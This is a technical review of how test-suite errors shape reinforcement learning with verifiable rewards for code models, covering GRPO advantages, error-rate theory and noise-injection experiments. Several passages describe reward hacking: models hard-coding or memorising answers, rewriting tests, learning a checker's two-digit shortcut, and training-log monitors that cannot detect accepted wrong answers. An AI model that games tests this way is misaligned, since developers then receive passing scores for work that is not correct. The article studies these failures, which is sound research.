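# How the Strictness of Test Suites Affects Reinforcement Learning for Code

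## How test suites become rewards and how they err

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the term. Its method kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer, with a verification function. For programming tasks, that function is usually a test suite, a set of inputs that are each paired with the output or behaviour a correct program should produce. The training software runs the model's program on the inputs and gives a reward if the results match.

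Tests take few resources to run and need no human reader, but no finite suite covers every input on which a program might fail, and some suites require details that the problem statement never mentions. A suite can therefore reward wrong programs and fail to reward correct ones, and training pushes the model towards whatever the suite accepts. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers in RLVR and found seemingly conflicting conclusions. Some researchers conclude that an imperfect checker is good enough, while others conclude that errors ruin training. They attribute most of the conflict to treating different kinds of error as one, so definitions matter more than usual here.

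### One training step

Most of the studies train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one step into four parts. First the model writes several programs for the same problem, often eight or sixteen. Each attempt is a rollout, and the attempts at one problem form a group. Next the suite runs on every rollout, and each rollout receives a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. The algorithm then converts rewards into advantages:

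advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Finally, an update to the model's parameters makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The effect grows with the size of the advantage. In practice, each step uses many problems. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 1,024 programs per step, and ran 768 steps.

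A rollout is scored only against other attempts at the same problem, so the suite must rank those attempts correctly. *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (word fragment) of an answer, so the update cannot single out the good lines of a program. If a wrong program passes, the update makes its bug more likely along with the rest of the code.

### Wrong programs that pass, correct programs that fail

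A false positive is a wrong program that the suite accepts. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python exercises. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. In condensed form, ChatGPT's answer was:

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
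    return list(set(shared))
```

The middle line sorts the shared elements, but the last line turns them into a set, which does not preserve their order, and then back into a list. The function still passes HumanEval's tests because their shared elements are numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, which Python's standard interpreter happens to return from a set in ascending order. Liu and colleagues added a test in which both lists are [6, 8, 1]. The function fails it, returning [8, 1, 6].

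A false negative is a correct program that the suite rejects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found one in a task from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The request was for a warning that an old way of passing JSON text was being phased out, with no wording specified. A line such as `warnings.warn("Literal JSON input is deprecated.", FutureWarning)` would have met the request, but the hidden test accepted only the exact sentence that the library's maintainers had written. All eight rollouts in one group added the warning. Four failed only that test, while two reproduced the maintainers' sentence and passed, so GRPO reinforced that wording.

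Both definitions depend on judging which programs are correct, which nobody can do perfectly for real code. Researchers instead rely on a larger suite, old contest submissions with known verdicts, or close reading, all of which can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in HumanEval's reference solutions. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined programs that had passed a short suite but failed an extended one, and found that only about half were wrong. Many of the others failed because of defective tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

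Given a collection of programs whose correctness is known, a few rates describe a suite:

- true positive rate (TPR) = accepted correct programs ÷ all correct programs
- false positive rate (FPR) = accepted wrong programs ÷ all wrong programs
- true negative rate (TNR) = 1 − FPR
- precision = accepted correct programs ÷ all accepted programs
- Youden's J = TPR − FPR

*CodeContests+* (2025), which built new tests for a large collection of contest problems, measured TPR and TNR on up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. A low TPR points to invalid tests, since a correct program should pass any test that follows the problem's rules, while a low TNR points to thin coverage. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) instead reports precision and recall (another name for TPR), and associates high precision with "harder tests" and high recall with "more correct tests". However, precision depends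 on how many of the programs were correct to begin with, so the same suite has lower precision on harder problems. Youden's J, which Rad and colleagues put at the centre of their theory, combines TPR and TNR in one number. It equals 1 for a perfect suite, 0 for a suite that accepts wrong programs as often as correct ones, and is negative if wrong programs pass more often.

### What "strict" can mean

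People call a suite strict when it has many tests, when it accepts few wrong programs, or when it rejects many correct ones. A suite can have one of these properties without the others.

The number of tests is the easiest measure of a suite's strictness to obtain, but the least informative. HumanEval averages 9.6 tests per problem and Liu and colleagues' extended version averages 764.1, yet a subset of the extended version averaging 16.1 catches wrong programs about as well as the full version. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that the roughly 100 tests per problem in *CodeContests+* are similar enough to limit their benefit for training. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, rates a suite by how well it separates correct submissions from incorrect ones instead of by its number of tests.

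If a program must pass every test, adding a test cannot enlarge the set of accepted programs, so the FPR and TPR can fall but not rise. A test of a neglected input removes wrong programs, one that requires arbitrary wording removes correct ones, and a near copy of an existing test removes nothing. Replacing tests, however, can make a suite accept programs that it previously rejected. MBPP, a popular set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per problem, and its extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang found that MBPP+ keeps none of the original tests on 313 of 378 problems. New or replacement tests strengthen a suite if they make it reject more wrong programs. A stronger suite may still reject correct programs, and the number of tests does not show whether it does.

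### All tests or a fraction of them

A suite produces one verdict per test, and the training software has to condense them into a single reward. *RefineRL* (2026), a paper on competitive programming, describes pass-or-fail as the standard choice. The main alternative pays for the fraction of tests passed. For a program that passes k of K tests:

all-tests-pass reward = 1 if k = K, otherwise 0

fraction-passed reward = k ÷ K

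When the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a wrong program can receive most of the reward even if every test is correct. For example, if one test in a suite of four exposes the bug in `common`, the fraction-passed reward is 0.75, while the all-tests-pass reward is 0.

Faulty tests also have different effects under the two rules. Suppose one test in ten has a wrong expected output that no rollout produces. Under the all-tests-pass rule, the whole group scores 0. Under the fraction rule, every rollout's score and the group mean fall by a tenth of a point, so the advantages do not change. *X-Coder* (2026), which trained on synthetic tests with a labelling error of 5.27% per test, cites this partial cancellation as a protection. The cancellation fails when a faulty test affects rollouts unequally, for instance when a buggy program happens to produce the wrong output that the test expects.

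Partial credit still provides a training signal on hard problems where no rollout passes every test, but the value of that signal is doubtful. Li and colleagues trained three models under each rule, keeping the other settings fixed. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under GRPO, the fraction rule led early in training but ended about even, solving 40.9% of held-out problems in a single attempt, against 40.6% under the all-tests-pass rule. With Qwen3-4B, it ended lower, at 44.2% against 46.4%. They attribute these results to the fraction of tests passed being a poor measure of progress, since a brute-force shortcut can pass most tests while a nearly correct program with one slip can fail most of them. *Beyond Binary* (2026) likewise found that raw fraction-passed rewards, used alone, did worse than GRPO with a reward for the final outcome only.

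### A group of eight

The table shows an example group of eight rollouts under the all-tests-pass reward. Two programs are correct, two are subtly wrong in a way that a weak suite misses, and four are plainly wrong and fail any suite. The table gives each program's advantage under three suites, followed by each suite's mean reward, precision and J on this group.

| | Weak suite | Accurate strict suite | Strict suite that rejects one correct program |
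|---|---|---|---|
| One correct program | +1 | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| The other correct program | +1 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Each subtly wrong program | +1 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| Each plainly wrong program | −1 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| Mean reward | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Youden's J | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |

The weak suite accepts four of the eight programs, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and each accepted program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1. Two of those four programs are wrong, but the update reinforces them as much as the correct ones. A model can still improve under this suite because the update makes the plainly wrong programs, which the suite rejects, less likely. The accurate suite accepts only the two correct programs, which lowers the mean to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. Each correct program then gets a larger advantage,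 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, because fewer programs pass.

With the unfair suite, on the right, only one program gets a positive advantage, and the other correct program gets the same advantage as a wrong one. This suite has perfect precision but a lower J than the weak suite. A third measure is the average advantage of the correct programs minus that of the wrong ones, which Rad and colleagues use as the basis of their learning equation. It is 1.33 for the weak suite, 2.31 for the accurate one and 1.51 for the unfair one. All three measures rank the accurate suite first or tied for first, but they differ on which faulty suite is worse.

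The exact values in the table depend on the convention used to calculate the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, notes that this is true of group standard deviations in general. The variance here is divided by the number of rollouts, which is eight. Software that divides by seven would change +1.73 to +1.62 and scale the other advantages by the same factor, leaving their signs and order unchanged.

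If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, whether they all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. The test suite therefore affects which problems contribute to training. A suite lenient enough to accept all eight programs above would give the correct and wrong ones the same reward. If the suite were so harsh that it rejected both correct programs, all eight rewards would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from having solved the problem twice.

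### Errors that recur

A real suite normally gives the same program the same verdict every time. If `common` passes once, it passes whenever the model writes it again. Zhang calls such errors persistent. Each one rewards a particular mistake on a particular problem every time the model makes it. Many experiments inject errors that do not persist. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped test outcomes with a fixed probability and redrew the flips each time training returned to a problem. They state that these resampled errors do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

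Repeated attempts average out reward errors that are resampled each time, but not persistent ones. Suppose the model attempts a problem many times, writing the same wrong program on ten attempts and a correct one on another ten. If resampled errors flip a fifth of the rewards, the wrong program earns reward about twice and the correct one about eight times, so the correct program earns more on average. With a persistent false positive, the wrong program earns reward all ten times, as the correct one does.

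In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on the problem and on features of the answer. A model can learn to produce or avoid the features that trigger a systematic error, so the error rates may change during training. Test suite errors are systematic in this sense, although a model will not necessarily find and learn to repeat every one.

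### Which outcomes count

The main outcome is the held-out score, which is accuracy on problems outside the training set, graded by one fixed reference suite. Learning speed, the number of steps a model needs to reach a given score, should be measured separately because a faulty suite may slow training without lowering the final score. Egashira and colleagues distinguish delays, where a run reaches the usual accuracy late, from plateaus, where it stalls below that accuracy, and collapses, where accuracy eventually falls. Stopping a run early makes it hard to tell a delay from a plateau.

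The remaining outcome is deliberate cheating, where code earns reward by exploiting the checker instead of attempting the task, for example by rewriting the tests or hard-coding known answers. The `common` function doesn't count as cheating because it is a real attempt at the task that contains a bug. Cheating can be almost invisible in a benchmark score. *X-Coder* reports a manual inspection of 700 programs from its trained model, of which 60 contained a cheating pattern, mostly memorised sample answers. Because 59 of those failed every hidden test, the cheating barely changed the benchmark score.

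Training reward does not belong among these outcomes, because the suite under study computes it. In the group of eight, the same programs had a mean reward of 0.50, 0.25 or 0.125, depending on the suite. In Zhang's experiment, the models trained on the looser suite collected 8.37 percentage points more training reward, while held-out scores differed by 0.20 points. Zhang and colleagues found that training with added tests lowered the reward on the affected tasks by about 13 points. When they used the added tests to regrade programs from models that had never trained with them, the reward fell by about the same amount. Most of the drop therefore came from the grading, and the models' behaviour had hardly changed. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting an oracle reward, the average reward under the best available judgement of correctness, alongside the training reward.

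### Changing only the suite

Suppose a laboratory trains one model on an old dataset with weak tests and another on a new dataset with better tests, and the second model scores higher. The improvement could come from the better tests or from the problems, which also differ and may be more numerous or of a more suitable difficulty. Isolating the effect of the tests requires keeping the problems the same and changing only the test suite. Zhang's two sets of runs use the same 250 MBPP problems, starting model, settings, number of steps and five random seeds, which fix the random choices made during training. Zhang then grades all the resulting models with a single suite.

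Seeds matter because chance effects are large. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, runs that differed only in their seed had standard deviations of 1.0 to 3.7 points on held-out benchmarks, about the size of the effects the team was looking for. Matching the seeds removes some of this variation, and repeating the comparison over several seeds shows how much is left. Compute also needs to be controlled. A stricter suite tends to produce more groups in which every rollout fails, and software that follows *DAPO* draws extra rollouts to replace them. Two runs with the same number of steps could then differ in how many programs the model wrote, and gains from the extra sampling might be mistaken for a benefit of better tests.

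Zhang and colleagues make two comparisons, the second better controlled than the first. The first compares the original training set with an audited set of 512 tasks. The two sets match in size and difficulty but share only 314 tasks, so a difference in scores reflects the removal and replacement of tasks as well as fairer grading. The second compares the audited set with a version that adds tests to 143 of the same 512 tasks. The seeds and task order are also the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the added tests.

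A new suite can change the TPR, the FPR, and the number of groups that carry any signal all at once, and even the tighter design measures only their combined effect. Researchers who inject errors at chosen rates can vary one rate at a time, but the errors they inject are simpler than those of real suites.

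## What theory predicts about error rates and learning

Rad and colleagues worked out how GRPO should respond to any combination of true and false positive rates. They track the probability p that the model answers a given problem with a wrong program. They conclude that reward errors change how fast p falls but not its final value, as long as the suite accepts correct programs more often than wrong ones. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, and real test suites violate the most important one.

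### From advantages to an equation

Suppose the suite accepts every correct program with probability TPR and every wrong one with probability FPR, regardless of what the program looks like. A rollout then passes with probability

q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − Jp

A reward that equals 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has variance σ² = q(1 − q). In a large group, the mean and standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula are close to q and σ, so the average advantages are

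correct programs: (TPR − q) ÷ σ = Jp ÷ σ

wrong programs: (FPR − q) ÷ σ = −J(1 − p) ÷ σ

The difference between them is J/σ. In the earlier group of eight, the weak suite had a J of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the gap of 1.33.

The next step converts advantages into a change in p. In the simplest version of the model, a single adjustable number z sets the odds of a wrong program, with p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Each rollout moves z by its advantage multiplied by the slope of the log-probability of that kind of answer. The slope is 1 − p for a wrong program and −p for a correct one. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

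average push on z = p × (1 − p) × [−J(1 − p)/σ] + (1 − p) × (−p) × [Jp/σ] = −(J/σ) p(1 − p)

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying by this factor and by the learning rate η, and treating training steps as continuous time t, gives the equation:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

The factor p(1 − p) enters twice. The first is there because GRPO learns by comparing correct and wrong programs, and this comparison provides little signal when nearly all rollouts are of one kind. The second is there because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when its odds shift slightly. With a perfect suite, J is 1 and σ is the square root of p(1 − p), so the speed is proportional to p(1 − p) raised to the power 3/2. Learning is fastest at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 times slower at 0.1 or 0.9.

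Rad and colleagues also consider the case where there are many different correct and wrong programs. This adds a factor to their equation that depends on how evenly the model spreads its attempts over those programs. The factor is always positive, so it affects the speed of learning but not its direction.

### Three regimes

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model ends up solving the problem every time. If J is zero, the average update is zero and p changes only by chance. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1, because the updates favour wrong programs.

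Given enough training, a test suite that passes 60% of correct programs (TPR 0.6) and 50% of incorrect ones (FPR 0.5) would bring the model to perfect accuracy, just as a flawless suite would. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" because these errors affect how fast the model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches.

They put the slowdown at 1/J, so a J of 0.5 means twice as many steps. But in their equation, the speed relative to a perfect suite is J√(p(1 − p)) ÷ σ, which depends on more than J. A suite with a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25 has a J of 0.5 and needs twice as many steps when p is around 0.5, but about three times as many when p is around 0.1 or 0.9. A suite with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.5 has the same J, but near the end of training it needs only about 1.4 times as many. J gives the direction of learning, but the speed also depends on which kind of error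 the suite makes and how far training has progressed.

### The last few errors

The difference between the two kinds of error is largest late in training, when p is small. If the suite sometimes rejects correct programs, σ approaches a fixed value, σ₀ = √(TPR(1 − TPR)), and the equation reduces to

dp/dt ≈ −η (J/σ₀) p², so p ≈ σ₀ ÷ (ηJt)

If the suite never rejects a correct program, σ shrinks along with p, approximately as √(Jp), and

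dp/dt ≈ −η √J p^(3/2), so p ≈ 4 ÷ (η²Jt²)

Reducing the remaining errors tenfold takes ten times as much training in the first case but only about 3.2 times as much in the second.

When almost every program is correct and the suite accepts all correct programs, every failing program is wrong. Failures are also rare, so the standard deviation is small and each failure gets a large negative advantage. If the suite rejects some correct programs, most failures at this stage are correct programs. These extra failures keep the standard deviation higher, so the few remaining wrong programs get smaller negative advantages.

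False positives do not change the form of the tail. A suite that never rejects a correct program keeps the faster 1/t² decline even if it accepts many wrong ones, although a lower J slows the decline by a constant factor.

### A lenient suite and a harsh one

Suppose suite A accepts every correct program and 30% of wrong ones, while suite B accepts 80% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. Their J values are close, at 0.70 and 0.75. The table gives J/σ, the average advantage of correct programs over wrong ones, at three stages of learning.

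| Probability of a wrong program, p | Perfect suite | Suite A (TPR 1.00, FPR 0.30) | Suite B (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.68 |

At p = 0.9, wrong programs are so common that they make up 73% of the programs suite A accepts and 36% of those suite B accepts. At p = 0.1, every program suite A rejects is wrong, but 65% of those suite B rejects are correct. In this theoretical model, false positives are most harmful while a task is still hard, and false negatives are most harmful once the language model has nearly learned it. The two suites are equally good at about p = 0.45.

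Bringing p from 0.9 down to 0.5 takes 1.75 times as many steps with suite A as with a perfect suite, and 1.35 times as many with suite B. Bringing it from 0.1 down to 0.01 takes 1.2 times as many with suite A and about 3.6 times as many with suite B. A laboratory whose model rarely solves its training problems should therefore worry more about wrong programs that pass, while one improving a strong model should worry more about correct programs that fail.

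In Rad and colleagues' training runs, which began at about 13% accuracy, false positives did more harm than false negatives at a J of 0.3. They present this as support for their result on late-time tails, but that result favours the suite with only false positives, which did worse. The starting value of J/σ, which was 0.68 for that suite and 1.56 for the one with only false negatives, fits the outcome better.

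### Finite runs, penalties and small groups

The claim about the end point applies only if training continues indefinitely. Suppose a laboratory starts each run at p = 0.9 and stops it when a perfect suite would have reached p = 0.1. By the same equation, p is then 0.38 with suite A and 0.24 with suite B. Accuracy is 90% with the perfect suite, 62% with suite A and 76% with suite B, and anyone who looked only at these final scores would conclude that the errors had lowered the maximum achievable accuracy.

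Some errors limit how good the model can eventually get, however long it trains. Many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the one it started from. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles at an intermediate value, where the penalty and the reward balance. A weaker reward signal leaves p closer to its starting value. For example, suppose p starts at 0.9 and the penalty coefficient is one tenth of the learning rate. In the two-outcome model, p settles at 0.17 with a perfect suite and at 0.43 with a suite that has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25.

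The derivation also ignores clipping, the limit that GRPO places on how much one update can gain from changing an answer's probability. Rad and colleagues prove that clipping has no first-order effect when the steps are small enough, because only larger steps reach the limit. Clipping may have mattered in a case that Gupta and Joshi describe, where random rewards, for which J is zero, raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation for the Qwen result is that clipping amplified the model's existing tendencies, and another is that the model had already been exposed to the benchmark.

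Group size also matters. The formula uses the σ of an infinitely large group, which can shrink without limit, but no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65 in absolute value. Averaged over all possible outcomes for a group of eight, the advantage gap between correct and wrong programs at p = 0.9 is 1.33 for suite A and 1.70 for suite B. At p = 0.1, it is 1.69 for suite A and 1.49 for suite B. The same suite leads at each stage as in the table, but suite A's late lead is much smaller than in the table, and the 1/t² tail eventually becomes a 1/t tail.

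Finally, the model must already write a correct program some of the time. At p = 1 the equation gives no movement, and when p is close to 1, correct programs are rarely sampled. If 1% of attempts are correct, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a correct program. The other groups can still produce updates if the suite accepts wrong programs. With an FPR of 0.30, 94% of these all-wrong groups receive mixed rewards, and GRPO reinforces whichever programs passed. These updates cancel out on average if the suite's errors are random, but they may not cancel out with a real suite.

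### A wrong program that always passes

The equation gives all wrong programs the same chance of passing and treats each verdict as an independent draw. Neither assumption holds for a real test suite, whose errors are persistent. Similar programs tend to pass or fail together, and so do similar answers in mathematics. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined the rollouts of Qwen models, and Gupta and Joshi cite its estimate of a 0.53 correlation between verifier failures within groups of eight, where 0 would mean no clustering. Shared problem difficulty may explain part of this correlation. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, also bases its formulas on constant error rates and excludes errors that depend on the particular answer.

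A test suite can have a high average J and still accept a particular mistake every time, because the average includes all the wrong programs that the suite catches. HumanEval's tests, for example, always accept the faulty `common` function, so the FPR for that program is 1. For this mistake alone, J is therefore TPR − 1, which is zero if the suite accepts all correct programs and negative if it rejects any.

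An example with three programs shows how misleading the average can be. Suppose the model writes a correct program on 10% of attempts, a buggy program that always passes the suite on 15%, and a program that always fails on 75%. If the suite makes no other errors, it accepts one sixth of wrong attempts, so its J is 0.83, and the equation predicts that p will fall to zero.

Tracking the three programs separately gives the opposite result. The correct program and the bug receive the same reward and so have the same advantage, but the model writes the bug more often, so the bug is reinforced more. At first both programs' shares grow while the failing program's share shrinks. The correct program's share peaks at about 23%, when the bug's share is 58%. After that the bug displaces the correct program too, and accuracy declines towards zero while the training reward continues to rise. The suite's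 average J is still about 0.25 at the turning point, so accuracy starts to fall while J is in the range where the equation guarantees improvement.

If the starting shares are reversed, with the correct program at 15% and the bug at 10%, the correct program takes over and the bug eventually disappears. A persistent false positive can be harmless or ruinous, depending on how common it was before training.

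Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the rule behind this example. They assume a checker that never rejects correct answers and an idealised form of training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For one correct answer, one accepted wrong answer and one rejected answer,

rate of change of log(bug ÷ correct) = (1 − acceptance) × (bug − correct)

where "bug" and "correct" are the probabilities of the two accepted answers and "acceptance" is their sum. Dividing by σ, as GRPO does, changes the speed of this contest but not its path. Rad and colleagues' analysis already contains a similar contest among correct programs, in which the one that was most common at the start drives out the others. A wrong program that always passes simply joins it.

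In real models, the same parameters produce every program, so reinforcing one program changes the probability of others. Moya and colleagues therefore split the growth of accepted errors into two parts. One comes from the reward that the errors themselves receive, and it increases with their share of accepted answers. The other, which they call leakage, arises when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. For example, rejected programs might tend to be long, correct ones shorter, and accepted buggy ones shortest because they skip an edge case. A change that makes the model write shorter programs would then help the buggy ones most. Leakage can also be negative, which slows the growth of accepted errors.

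Simulations in which answers shared parameters started with different fractions of wrong answers among those accepted. When 10% were wrong, accuracy rose throughout the recorded training. At 30% it rose and then fell, even though correct answers began in the majority, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The rule that the more common program wins is therefore not reliable for a real network.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with ordinary GRPO on a digit-replacement task. The checker tested only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They designed the experiment to make the error easy to learn, since the prompts supplied the shortcut and the model had practised it in earlier fine-tuning.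 The result shows that collapse is possible under GRPO, but it doesn't show that collapse is likely with an ordinary test suite.

A monitor that reads only the training logs cannot reliably detect when a checker accepts wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same checker and the same random choices. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. The rewards are identical, so the updates and logs are identical too. Researchers can distinguish the cases by using knowledge of the task from outside the checker. When Moya and colleagues supplied true labels for a random quarter of accepted answers and used them to correct the updates, 95.2% of the model's test answers were correct. Additional tests serve a similar purpose if they catch wrong programs that the original suite accepts.

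Persistence has a milder effect on false negatives. Suppose a suite always rejects one style of correct program and always accepts another. Training moves the model towards the accepted style, and once the rejected style is rare, the suite hardly ever rejects a correct program. The slow 1/t tail then disappears, but the model learns an arbitrary convention, as with the exact pandas warning. If the suite rejects every correct program the model can write, the model learns nothing useful from the problem.

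Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO the largest gap in the field. In existing models, a persistent bug either dies out or takes over, but in practice it may do neither. In Zhang's runs on MBPP, the share of wrong programs that passed stayed flat in two of three model families. One possible reason is that groups in which every rollout passes give no training signal, so their mix of correct and buggy programs stops changing.

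## Experiments that inject errors into the reward

Researchers test such predictions by corrupting a trusted checker's results at a known rate during training, then evaluating the resulting models with the original checker. The outcome depends heavily on whether the errors affect single rollouts, whole groups, or every answer that shares some feature.

### Random flips on code problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO with groups of eight. For each rollout, the software ran the real tests, then gave a reward of 1 with probability TPR if the program passed and FPR if it failed. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems, with no KL penalty. They measured accuracy on 594 other problems, of which the model solved about 12.8% before training.

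| J | FPR | TPR | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Accuracy rose throughout training at every positive J, and it rose faster at higher J. Accuracy barely changed when J was zero. The sign of J therefore predicted the direction of learning in all six settings.

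The sizes of the gains also fit the theory fairly well if the calculation uses groups of eight rather than infinitely large ones. Suppose the model solves every problem 12.8% of the time. The average advantage of correct programs over wrong ones then starts at 61% of its clean value in the setting with a J of 0.7. In the two settings with a J of 0.3, it starts at 33% with only false negatives and 27% with only false positives. The actual accuracy gains were 73%, 40% and 23% of the clean gain, respectively. With infinite groups, the setting with a J of 0.7 and the one with only false negatives would have started at the same level. In groups of eight, a checker that rejects 70% of correct programs leaves about 73% of groups with no rewarded rollout, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

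These runs could not show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training, because all the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves would end with more training.

The collapse at a J of −0.1 was much faster than the equation implies. The initial push in the wrong direction was only about 8% as strong as the push in the right direction with clean rewards. That suggests accuracy would drop by less than a point, but it fell almost to zero. One possible cause is that a deteriorating model writes longer answers. The training software gives zero reward to any answer that exceeds the length limit, which would add false negatives to the injected ones and lower J further.

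### Four ways to flip test results

Plesner and colleagues asked whether the arrangement of errors matters as well as their rate. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 MBPP problems and validated them on 90 others. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the fraction passed. With 16 rollouts per problem, the results form a grid of 16 rows and three columns. The team flipped passes to failures and failures to passes with probability p, in four ways:

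- **Single results:** each of the 48 results flips independently.
- **Rollouts:** all three results for one program flip together.
- **Tests:** one test's results flip for all 16 programs.
- **Whole groups:** all 48 results flip together.

An answer without a code block received a penalty of −0.25, which never flipped. Validation used the uncorrupted tests.

The experiments tested whole-group flips most thoroughly, with 37 runs of Qwen3 8B, including clean runs. The table shows the average of two late evaluations, at steps 239 and 259, to avoid selecting each run's best evaluation.

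| Share of groups flipped | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
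| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The average loss stays under one point through 20% and reaches two points at 30%. At 50%, the runs vary so much that the interval extends past the range of possible scores.

The damage at 40% also depends on the measure. The share of problems the model solved in a single attempt peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% after clean training, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts peaked at 89.4% in both cases.

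The other arrangements received only one or two runs each, all at a flip rate of 10%. These are the best validation scores:

| What flips, at 10% | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Whole groups | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Tests | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Rollouts | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping rollouts or single results lowered both models' scores by at least three points, more than flipping 30% of whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's. The exact gaps are uncertain with so few runs, but much of the pattern follows from simple algebra.

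### Why whole-group flips do little damage

Take a group in which no answer receives the format penalty. A whole-group flip changes each reward r to 1 − r, so the group mean m becomes 1 − m. Each rollout's distance from the mean changes sign:

(1 − r) − (1 − m) = −(r − m)

The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage A becomes −A. Since this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

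(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At a flip rate of 20%, the average update still points in the right direction, with 60% of its original strength. Its strength falls to 40% at a flip rate of 30% and to zero at 50%. If every program in a group passes, flipping has no effect, because every program then fails and the advantages are still zero.

Flipping the verdicts of individual rollouts disturbs groups in which every program is correct. If one verdict flips in such a group of 16, that program's advantage is −3.87. At a 10% flip rate, about 81% of all-correct groups contain at least one flipped verdict. The resulting updates cancel on average, but they add noise to training. In groups with both correct and wrong programs, rollout flips also increase the standard deviation, which shrinks the useful advantages. For large groups in which 90% of programs are correct and the rest fail every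 test, flipping 10% of whole groups preserves 80% of the average advantage of correct programs over wrong ones, while flipping 10% of rollouts preserves about 63%.

Flipping test results has a mild effect for a different reason. When the result of one test in three is flipped, a program that passed every test scores 2/3 and a program that failed every test scores 1/3. If every program in the group passed all the tests or failed all of them, dividing by the standard deviation restores the original advantages exactly. Programs that passed only some tests can still change rank.

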